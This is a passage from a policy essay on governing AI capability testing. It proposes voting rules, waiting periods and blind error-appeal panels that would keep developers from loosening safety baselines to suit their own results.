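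ARI's plan for a federal regulator has a different safeguard. Standards could never fall below a level already set, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The rule against lowering standards removes the temptation to lobby for weaker ones. Taken literally, it would also preserve mistakes. If a threshold were based on a faulty trial, the regulator might have to enforce it for years.

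A body could instead make rules harder to loosen than to tighten. The table shows one way this could work for a hypothetical board of five independent experts, three developers and one open-source representative.

| Change | Who decides | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing used questions | Technical staff | At the next round of tests |
| Tightening a baseline | Five of the nine members | After three months |
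| Loosening a baseline | Four of the six members who don't represent the developers | After six months |
| Tightening in an emergency | The chair | At once, but it lapses after 60 days unless the board confirms it |

Whether a change loosens a baseline isn't always obvious. In the invented novice trial, giving the comparison group internet access makes the test more realistic, but it also cuts the model's ratio from 3 to 1.5, which is below the threshold. The board could settle this by applying the old and new baselines to the last few models it tested. If any model crossed the threshold under the old baseline but not under the new one, the change would count as a loosening. It might still be right, but it would need the larger majority and the longer wait.

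### Stopping a party from reopening the rules when it is about to fail

The six-month wait is the main safeguard against developers changing a baseline to suit their own results. Suppose a developer gets a bad result two months before a planned launch. Even if it persuaded the board to change the baseline that day, it would have to postpone the launch by four months to benefit. A developer that expected a bad result a year ahead could still request a change in time. The body could therefore require anyone who proposes a change to disclose every result it already has on the affected test, including results for unreleased models.

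The developer's rivals shouldn't decide either, because they may gain if its model stays off the market. So the invented board excludes all three developers from a vote to loosen a baseline, not just the one that requested the change.

A developer that is about to fail a test will sometimes be right that the test is flawed. A question may have a wrong answer key, or a software fault may have given the comparison group too little help. Developers should be able to report such errors at any time to a small panel that doesn't know whose model is affected or whether the correction would help it. The safeguards triggered by the original result would stay in place during the appeal. If the panel found an error, it would rescore every model that had taken the test, including any that had passed because of the error.
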